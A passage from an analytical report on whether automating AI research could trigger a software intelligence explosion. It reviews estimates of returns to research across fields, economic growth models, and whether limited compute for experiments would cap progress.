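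Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress and find that fully automating software research, along with 5% of other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. So software research could have an r below 1 and still be part of an explosion, which makes a low estimate of r less reassuring than the fixed-compute model implies. The six-year figure is much less certain than the condition for a singularity. The simulation starts with software research fully automated and, as the chip example shows, a singularity that soon requires either loops well above the threshold or very fast progress at the start. The result isn't independent support for Forethought's odds, because Forethought based its piece on then-unpublished mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden,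 two of Davidson's co-authors.

### The argument from increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy, and their argument does not depend on AI software improving. They write output as Y = AK^α, where A is now the general level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which includes the computers that run AI workers. (They call the exponent β, but this report already uses β for idea difficulty.) Part of output pays for more capital and part pays for research.

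Suppose output doubles and stays at the new level. Investment doubles too, so the capital stock eventually doubles, which multiplies output by 2^α. Research spending also doubles, which eventually multiplies technology by 2^r. Together they multiply output by 2^(r+α). If r + α is above 1, output more than doubles, so each increase leads to a larger one and growth is hyperbolic. The 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho gives this condition.

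Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the US economy, so α has to exceed 0.68. Elsewhere in the paper they give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves an α of 0.3 for capital. That makes α + r 0.62 in today's economy, well short of the required 1. Companies can't use profits to build more human workers, but once AI can substitute for those workers, they can build more AI, and α could rise to about 1. The standard reason for expecting 1 is the replication argument, which says that doubling every factory, machine and worker should double output. With α = 1, the condition holds for any positive r, however quickly ideas get harder to find.

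The argument is weakest in assuming that every input can be copied. Land cannot be, and the energy supply may expand slowly. If inputs that nobody can accumulate made up more than 0.32 of the total exponent, growth would no longer be hyperbolic at this r. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that critics who cite such limits have not shown that the limits would bind soon. But they warn that the prediction extends growth models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

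They define "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year, which doesn't require a singularity. They show this with a second model in which technology never improves and the economy only builds more machines and AI workers. From the price of AI hardware and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, they calculate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000 in compute. At that price, an economy that saved at least a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. Investment delays of a few years would lower the growth rate only slightly. But this growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic, because doubling every input only doubles output. For growth to be hyperbolic, technology has to improve as well.

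Davidson and colleagues give AI research the central role. Their six-year path begins in software, where progress is already fast, and spreads to other sectors over time. In the increasing-returns argument, the feedback loop runs through all of production, and the condition r + α > 1 does not determine when growth will accelerate. An economy could meet this condition and still take decades to accelerate noticeably.

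The speed of compute's response therefore matters as much as its size. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Data centres that draw more than a gigawatt typically take several years. Crusoe planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after starting construction, while Meta's larger Hyperion cluster has a lead time of four to five years. In the example with β = 0.5, the path to the singularity takes less than three years. Most of the compute added in that time would come from factories and data centres that companies had already planned when it began, so h would be close to zero and r alone would have to exceed 1. AI might shorten construction times, but it would have to do so early to make a difference. If r is below 1, progress continues for much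 longer, and compute has time to respond.

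## Are the measured returns to software research high enough?

If new chips arrive too slowly to matter, growth is hyperbolic only if r for software alone exceeds 1. Researchers have estimated r for chess engines, image recognition, language models and a few other kinds of software. Most central estimates are above 1, but the one with the best data is below 1, and the errors are large enough that the true value for AI could be above or below 1.

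### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method needs only two numbers. On a steady path, where research input and efficiency both grow exponentially, Jones's equation has efficiency growing λ/β times as fast as input, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Equivalently, r is the doubling time of research input divided by the doubling time of efficiency. It exceeds 1 if efficiency has grown faster than research input.

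In computer vision, the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues measure research input by the number of people who published deep-learning papers in the field. Their estimate of r, 1.45, implies that this number doubled about every 13 months. If a wider count that included researchers in neighbouring fields doubled only every 24 months, r would be 2.7. If a narrow count of the leading teams doubled every eight months, r would be 0.9. The efficiency data are the same in each case, so whether the model predicts a singularity can depend on who is counted. This choice matters most in young fields, where a narrow count starts from a small base and can grow far faster than a broad one.

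Economists have the same trouble with older technologies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated returns to research across the US economy and in several industries. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not construct a research series covering the generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

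The ratio can also mislead even when the input data are perfect. A field with a constant number of researchers still makes some progress, and dividing that progress by zero growth in input would make r infinite. When input does grow, the method attributes all of the progress to that growth, including progress that would have happened without it. This isn't a problem if the field is on a steady growth path, but it may be far from one.

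With many measurements over time, researchers can instead fit Jones's equation directly by finding the λ and β that best reproduce the whole record. This works only if the growth rate of research input varies enough for them to estimate how efficiency responds. If input and efficiency both grow at constant rates, many pairs of λ and β fit equally well, and researchers can recover only their ratio.

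### The chess engine Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has unusually good records. Its developers measure how much each new version gains in Elo, the rating system for chess players, and they know how much extra computing time would produce the same gain. Erdil and colleagues use this relationship to convert ratings into efficiency, so about 99 Elo points count as a doubling of efficiency. They measure research input by the number of tests that developers run each day to check proposed changes. They have daily data on input and 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

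Over that period, efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is 2.4. The fitted value of r is only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, testing growth of 23% a year could sustain efficiency growth of about 19% a year. According to the fit, most of the 55% came from a faster early phase that would have faded.

The threshold of 1 is little more than one standard error above the estimate, so the chess data do not rule out hyperbolic growth. The fitted parameters are also close, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. If AI research had the same parameters and AIs did all of it on fixed compute, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before.

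Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those from other fields because the data are much better, but it covers only one program with one narrow goal. Progress may also partly drive the number of tests, since developers might test more when a line of work looks promising. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this. They did find that a model in which testing affects progress fits significantly better than one in which it has no effect (p = 0.004). Many published estimates of research returns lack even this evidence.

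### Fields with a single growth rate

For most software, progress has been measured only as an average over many years. For these fields, Erdil and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They start with a very wide range of possible values for r, centred on 1 and running from about 0.03 to 37, and narrow it using the average growth rate of efficiency and a yearly count of authors. The table gives their results, along with doubling times for the number of authors, which are calculated from their simple ratios. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

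| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (training) | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (experience needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

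SAT solvers improved much more slowly than AI, but they have the highest r because their efficiency doubled four times for each doubling in the number of researchers. So fast progress does not by itself mean high returns to research.

Only the SAT-solver interval lies wholly above 1, and the growth rate behind it is little more than a guess. Erdil and colleagues derived that rate from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a claim in one paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

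One data point per field is too few to test whether Jones's equation fits. The intervals therefore show only the uncertainty about r that remains if the equation is correct and authors are the right input, so they understate the total uncertainty.

### Estimates for language models

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill apply the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again using publications to measure research input. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, the field closest to the systems that might automate AI research. Its 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

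Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, as if researchers made each other more productive and never duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic and attribute it to the thin data. They hope the ratio of the two parameters is still usable even though the separate values are not. If so, the estimates may help show whether growth accelerates, but they are much less useful for predicting how quickly, because the pace depends on λ − β.

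Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input at a single company. Each year from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency in language models improved about threefold. With staff as the only input, r, the measured return to research, is 1.3. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute should have about two thirds of the weight, which lowers r to 0.96. This figure assumes that compute grows along with labour. If compute for experiments stayed fixed, their further correction would lower every central estimate to below 1.

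OpenAI's records are more relevant to frontier AI than a count of papers, but they omit research done elsewhere. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and rival firms, where research effort has probably grown more slowly. Including that effort would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. The size of the increase depends on how useful outside ideas are, since a method invented on a small university cluster may not work in a very large training run.

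### How Eth and Davidson reach a range of 1 to 4

Eth and Davidson start from the same evidence and adjust it. They give most weight to the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and mention that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI gave an estimate at least as high for language models.

As an outside check, Eth and Davidson consider algorithms in general. For problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year. From 1970 to 2014, US employment in programming grew about 12-fold and the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, or very roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. However, few programmers and graduates work on improving algorithms, and Eth and Davidson ask readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

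Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r to account for two kinds of progress missing from the data. The first is post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, including fine-tuning it and connecting it to tools. Its gains multiply those from better training algorithms, so they think counting them could as much as double r. The second is new abilities, which could double r again because efficiency figures only measure how little compute a system needs to do what earlier systems could already do. After these adjustments, their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

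The adjustments are judgement calls, and the case for a factor of two is weaker than it may look. Because r depends on growth rates, a one-time efficiency gain from post-training raises r only temporarily. To double r, post-training would have to keep improving efficiency as fast as training algorithms do, with no increase in measured research effort.

Eth and Davidson also lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed compute, partly because growing compute may have kept making new easy discoveries possible. Each time training runs became larger, researchers could look for methods that had never been worth trying at a smaller scale. On fixed hardware, these easy discoveries would run out, and further ideas would be harder to find than the historical record implies. This lower range is the relevant one for an efficiency explosion, and it runs from half the threshold to twice the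 threshold.

### How software compares with the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.32 for the US economy, assuming that λ is 1. Research input grew 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew 1.41%. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 when they fitted the same data without fixing λ. Software therefore appears to respond several times as strongly to research as the economy does.

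The low figure of 0.25 is less certain than its frequent use suggests. Research input and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of data help separate λ from β only about as much as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that research input, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, had no effect on productivity. Their estimate of 0.25 depends on assuming that it had some effect. An economist might have good reasons to assume this, but they have to come from outside the dataset.

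Even if the estimate of 0.32 for the whole economy is correct, it would be a poor guide to AI, because the economy includes agriculture, construction and many services, where new ideas spread slowly. Estimates of r also vary too much between fields to pick a typical value and apply it everywhere. The value for computer chips, about 5, is some 15 times the value for the economy, although Eth and Davidson think the chip estimates may be too high.

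### Which way the errors point

A count of authors gives the right estimate of r if it grows at the same rate as true research effort, even if it misses most of the people involved. If the number of people it misses grew more slowly than the number it includes, the estimate is too low; if it grew faster, the estimate is too high. Language models draw heavily on other fields. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of them, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language researchers leaves out the vision researchers behind it. A count of authors also ignores changes in their quality. If a booming field attracted less able researchers, effective labour grew more slowly than the number of authors, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

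Most of the AI estimates measure training efficiency, while the basic model uses inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns to the two are. Inference efficiency may be improving faster. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, though some of the drop came from cheaper hardware. If the same researchers produced both kinds of progress, faster gains in inference would imply a higher r for inference.

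Data work is another possible source of error. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and the workers who produce it rarely author research papers. If data work grew faster than the number of authors, the estimates of r are too high.

Efficiency estimates can also omit part of the compute behind some data methods. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used about 3% of the compute that went into training the teacher. This is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if the teacher's compute is left out, and developers cannot repeat the gain without training another large model.

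Benchmarks can also make estimates of r too high. If companies tune their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, efficiency measured on those benchmarks rises faster than efficiency at real work.

### Gains that depend on scale

A more serious upward bias arises when growing compute makes an old idea more valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports experiments that trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced, at several scales and measured how well each predicted text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Other changes, such as improvements to the Transformer since its invention, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

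Epoch AI illustrates the effect with slightly different figures from the same work. The Transformer's advantage is 6.3-fold in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, so it roughly quadruples when compute rises 30-fold. If that relationship continued and training runs used four times as much compute each year, the measured gain from the Transformer would grow about 1.8-fold a year even if nobody discovered anything new.

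Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models uses a rate of progress of threefold a year. If 1.8-fold of that came only from running an existing idea at larger scale, new research would account for the remaining 1.7-fold. That is slightly less than half of the total when measured in doublings, so r would fall from 1.9 to about 0.9. The lower value would be the relevant one if compute were fixed, because the 1.8-fold part would stop.

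This calculation depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude of compute, and the slope could easily change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments with at most about 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs, whereas the training runs whose progress they try to explain used about 10^23. At that size, the combined gain from all the changes they study would be more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the Transformer and from Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. Their experiments also leave out post-training, and they take their estimate for data improvements from other work.

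Even so, the bias clearly makes estimates of r too high. Any gain that exists only because training runs grew should not count towards r in a model with fixed compute. AI researchers might replace such gains by finding ideas that work equally well at every scale, or ones that would already have paid off at today's scale had anyone thought of them. Epoch AI's author suspects that such ideas are hard to find, because human researchers have had strong reasons to look for them.

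### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely

To estimate r, researchers also need to know how fast efficiency has been rising, which is uncertain for language models. Epoch AI compares several studies that estimate the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use statistical models of how ability depends on compute and time. Aaron Scher (2025) tracks the fall in compute needed to reach a given ability, and a second study by Ho and colleagues (2025) tries three methods.

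| Study | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Scher's is an 80% interval and most of the others are 95% intervals. Epoch AI's author guesses about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Gundlach and colleagues explain only 2.2-fold a year, but they consider a limited set of changes.

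Companies publish little about how much compute they use, and a benchmark that separates this year's models may be too easy for next year's. Researchers therefore have few models to compare, and a single pair can greatly change the estimated rate of software progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would rise 5^12-fold, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. More plausibly, OpenAI had better software than xAI all along.

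Statistical models avoid such results by imposing a smooth trend, but they need assumptions that may be false. One is that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argues that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times lower, or substantially higher.

The studies also differ in what they count as progress. Ho and colleagues (2024) count only gains from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The other studies include some of the gains from post-training, but there is too little public data to measure those gains fully. They could be large. Epoch AI credits the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Leaving out post-training gains probably makes the older estimates too low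 for current systems.

An efficiency gain of tenfold a year also seems hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's training about a million times more efficient, although their designs are broadly similar. Better data and gains that depend on scale could account for much of the difference, but models that use r assume that efficiency grows through a steady supply of new ideas from researchers.

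The effect on r is smaller than the spread in the table suggests, because r depends on the number of doublings. Moving from threefold to tenfold progress a year, with the same growth in research input, raises r by a factor of about 2.1, so Ho and Whitfill's 1.9 would become 4. Epoch AI's author describes the increase as several-fold, more than this simple ratio supports. The author also notes that progress may have sped up recently, in which case the newer rate should not be divided by the growth of research input over an earlier decade.

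For language models, the choice of rate could double r, while removing gains that depend on scale could halve it. Neither correction is precise enough to show which effect is larger. After reviewing this evidence, Epoch AI's author thinks an explosion is less likely than before, mainly because compute seems to have contributed so much of the progress, but does not rule one out.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

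Ho and Whitfill doubt that further statistical work on existing data will settle whether the returns to software research are high enough. They propose experiments in which researchers control the inputs.

One set of experiments would measure how much progress comes from data. Researchers could train both old and new algorithms on both old and new datasets to separate the contribution of each. If better data accounted for most of the improvement, Ho and Whitfill would probably lower their odds of an explosion. They add that this result would not be decisive, because AI systems might also improve data, for instance by filtering it or generating new problems.

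They also suggest giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Random assignment would remove a problem with the chess estimate, which is that the prospect of progress may attract more resources. A developer could run a similar trial with AI researchers, varying the number of copies while holding compute for experiments fixed. This would come closer to measuring λ for AI labour than counting human authors does.

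Finally, it is unclear how often an algorithm that works in small training runs also works in large ones. If small tests were reliable, researchers could make more progress with the same compute. But checking whether they are reliable at the largest scale requires enough hardware for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Gundlach and colleagues had to keep their experiments small because they lacked compute.

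The companies where AI research is being automated already hold some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring standardised reports on AI research. They say analysts need to know how companies divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers in order to estimate r. With several years of these figures, analysts could measure research input at these companies directly instead of counting authors.

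## Would a shortage of compute for experiments stop the loop?

To find out whether a change makes an AI system more efficient, researchers usually have to train or run models with and without it and compare the results. These experiments need chips. The basic model treats labour as the only input to research. If research also needs experiments, a fixed stock of chips might cap progress no matter how many AI researchers a company can run.

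AI companies already use a great deal of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, counted broadly as any training that did not feed directly into a released model. Final training runs used the other 10%. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute.

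Someone who expects an explosion might accept that chips limit the pace of progress, but think that AIs would reach that limit and sustain a very fast pace. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a sceptic's reply, then argues against it. The sceptic's reasoning is that ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more experiments than the last. Once AIs have stopped wasting compute, they can't run more experiments without more chips, so progress slows.

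### Research with two inputs

Let C now stand for the compute that runs AI researchers, so that L = C × A as before, and let E stand for the compute that runs experiments. Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is total research effort, and it takes the place of L in Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ F^λ A^(1−β)

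If we measure E and L as multiples of their current levels, F starts at 1. At that point, 1% more compute raises F by the weight γ, in percent, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − γ)%.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing experiments, such as by choosing and designing them better. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = E^γ L^(1−γ).

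The table shows how much research effort rises if labour grows while compute for experiments stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs (γ = ½).

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
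| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 250,000 | no limit |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 0.91 makes little difference with a hundred times the labour, but it changes the result by a factor of more than four with a million times the labour.

### Which values of σ allow a singularity

Labour's share, s, is the percentage by which F rises when labour rises by 1%. The λ in the basic condition becomes λs, so growth accelerates as long as λs exceeds β, or equivalently, s exceeds 1/r. In the basic model s is always 1. With two inputs, s can change as labour grows, and σ determines whether it rises or falls.

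*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, works out where this leads in the long run. If σ is above 1, labour's share climbs towards 1 and the condition is the familiar one, λ > β. If σ = 1, the share stays at 1 − γ forever, and a singularity requires

(1 − γ)λ > β

If σ is below 1, labour's share falls towards zero. Research effort approaches a ceiling and the equation goes back to dA/dt = kA^(1−β), as with a fixed number of human researchers. A singularity would then require a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant team of humans could then set off an explosion without any AI labour. Jones's estimates of β are positive for both computer chips and the whole economy.

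Ho and Whitfill assume σ = 1 when they correct their estimates of r for fixed compute. To find γ, they start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute at 59% of the total. They get about 75% when they count only research staff and include pay in shares and a broader range of research spending, and they settle on two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which is consistent with their figure.

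With γ at two thirds, r has to exceed 3 instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill make the equivalent correction of keeping the threshold at 1 and dividing r by three, which lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. The 90% interval for language models, which was entirely above 1 before the correction, becomes 0.36 to 1.07. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning fall entirely below 1.

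Eth and Davidson halve r to account for fixed compute, which is equivalent to using a γ of one half. So the same r of 2.5 would be enough for a singularity with their correction but too low with Ho and Whitfill's. The budget share is also an imperfect guide to γ. It equals γ only if the last dollar a company spends on compute is as useful as the last dollar it spends on researchers. If a company can't get as many chips as it wants at the going price, it would be spending too little on compute, and γ would be higher than its budget suggests. If it can't find enough good researchers, γ would be lower.

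### What the spending of four companies suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They inferred σ from how companies respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is 1, a company that minimises its costs will use ten times as much compute per researcher and split its budget between the two as before. If it uses more than ten times as much, σ is above 1.

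With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (or 0.66 allowing for errors in the underlying data). At that value, compute would not be a bottleneck, and a tenfold fall in its relative price would lead a company to use about 380 times as much of it per researcher.

But a bigger frontier model may need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's main models. They now estimate σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

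One dataset gives opposite answers because the two versions measure the price of research compute differently. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. The first version uses the price of an operation, which was falling. In that version, companies moved money towards the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one thing can replace another. The second version uses the cost of a single experiment at frontier scale, which rose faster than wages because training runs were growing so fast. In that version, companies moved money towards the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

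Data on research compute are scarce. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, according to which OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they apply that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same for all companies and years, but if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be biased. The problem is worst for the near-frontier version, which defines the number of experiments as research compute divided by training compute. The assumed ratio makes that number constant, so the data contain no variation from which to estimate its importance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The 90% share for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite is also hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three, unless the two sources distinguish research from training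 differently.

Other parts of the dataset involve guesswork. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran. That holds for near-frontier experiments, where σ stays between −0.77 and 0.13, but less well for raw compute. With data from 2020 onwards, the raw-compute σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it is no longer clearly above 1. With a different calculation of compute prices, it is 0.89, which is below 1.

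One reason to prefer the pessimistic version is that accounting for the size of frontier models changed σ more than it should have if raw compute were the right input. But the raw-compute version uses better data. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### How tight would the limit be?

A σ below 1 rules out a singularity (for any positive β), but it doesn't say how far efficiency gets first. With unlimited labour, the labour term drops out of the formula and leaves

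F = γ^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, σ = 0.83 gives a ρ of −0.2 and a ceiling of 2^5, or 32, while σ = 0.71 gives a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of 2^2.5, or about 6. If λ is 1, AI software could at first improve at most 32 times or about 6 times as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers worked on it.

Epoch AI argued for a tight limit in a post that Davidson quotes. It takes a σ of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval, and concludes that a software-only singularity would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, but argues that labour and capital are complements in many parts of the economy, and that this is some evidence about AI research too.

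Davidson says he isn't sure where the tenfold figure comes from. The condition on labour's share gives one possible reading of it. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, acceleration ends once efficiency has grown by a factor of (r − 1)^2.5, because labour's share then drops below 1/r. That factor is less than ten for any r below 3.5.

At a σ of 0.83, growth would accelerate until efficiency had risen by a factor of (r − 1)^5. With r = 3 that is a 32-fold rise, though with λ = 0.7 the growth rate would peak only about a fifth above its starting value. With r below 2, growth would never accelerate, because labour's share starts at one half.

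These calculations begin with compute and labour equally important, but AI might change that suddenly. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by a thousand overnight, with σ at 0.83 and λ at 1. Research immediately becomes ten times as fast, but labour's share falls from 50% to 20%, so r would have to exceed 5 for progress to accelerate further. A company could therefore see a large jump in the pace of research, followed by a steady slowdown.

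Even with these caps, efficiency could rise a long way. Suppose β is 0.5 and efficiency currently grows fourfold a year. If progress began at the 32-fold cap and slowed only because ideas got harder to find, efficiency would rise about 540-fold in a year. At the 6-fold cap, it would rise about 25-fold. Both figures are upper limits because they assume unlimited labour from the first day.

The caps also depend on the weights. With Ho and Whitfill's γ of two thirds instead of one half, the 32-fold cap falls to 7.6 and the 6-fold cap to 2.8. The Gemini researcher's guess that tenfold compute would make research five times faster also suggests a lower cap, though a single guess is weak evidence. If the guess is right and σ is 0.71, γ must be almost 0.8, and unlimited labour would less than double the pace of research.

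### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that σ is as low in AI research as in manufacturing. He puts economists' estimates of σ at about 0.45 to 0.87, which corresponds to caps between 2 and 100 with equal weights. These estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. An explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the exact caps, though the true limit could be either tighter or looser.

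Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, and close to 1. Davidson cites Jones's explanation that firms can't make good use of extra workers at first but later find production methods that suit them. This takes human firms years, but fast AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks, so that compute held them back only briefly. But they would need methods that get more out of each experiment, and the supply of such methods may be limited.

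In an extreme case, Davidson notes, enough AIs could work through an experiment's arithmetic in their own reasoning, so that labour completely replaced experimental compute. He doesn't think this is practical. With fixed compute it would also be self-defeating, because the AIs' reasoning runs on chips too and would use far more operations than the experiment.

He puts more weight on quality. The economic estimates measure the effect of a factory hiring more workers, but AI researchers could also become cleverer and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The survey is very small, and the efficiency model leaves out gains in quality. But the model does allow for faster copies, which could check early results and stop a failing experiment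 sooner.

Davidson also estimates σ by considering how high the cap on the speed-up could plausibly be. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold, because they could invent better algorithms, run smaller experiments and optimise every part of the software. He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. He concedes that this argument will not persuade a sceptic who already believes in a low cap, since the two sides disagree about the height of the cap.

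Finally, AI may improve by several routes, and progress can continue if even one of them doesn't require large experiments. For example, developers can build better tools around an existing model or use its outputs to produce better training data. If one route requires less compute than the others, AI researchers will take it. How much this helps depends on how much AI can improve by that route.

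Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He thinks a shortage of compute for experiments probably wouldn't prevent the early stages of an explosion, but could well stop it after efficiency had grown by a few factors of ten.

### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

So far E has been a fixed number of operations. But researchers learn from the experiments themselves, and better software can reduce the compute each one takes. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

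If efficiency helps experiments as much as it helps AI labour, both inputs grow in proportion to A. In the constant-elasticity function, doubling both inputs doubles the result, so

F(A × E, A × C) = A × F(E, C)

Since E and C are fixed, F(E, C) is a constant. Substituting into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β)

This is the basic model with a different constant in front. The condition for a singularity is λ > β for any value of σ, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other. Ho and Whitfill's division by three would also no longer apply.

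If software was making experiments cheaper all along, the measured σ of 2.58 is too high. The true price of experiments would have fallen faster than the price of chips, so companies would have responded less strongly to each percentage fall in price. The true σ may be below 1, but under this assumption it no longer matters for the singularity.

The sceptic can answer that experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses, say, 1% as much compute as the largest training run. Better software makes the experiment more powerful, but it makes the frontier model more powerful by the same factor. The number of near-frontier experiments is then

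(A × research compute) ÷ (A × training compute)

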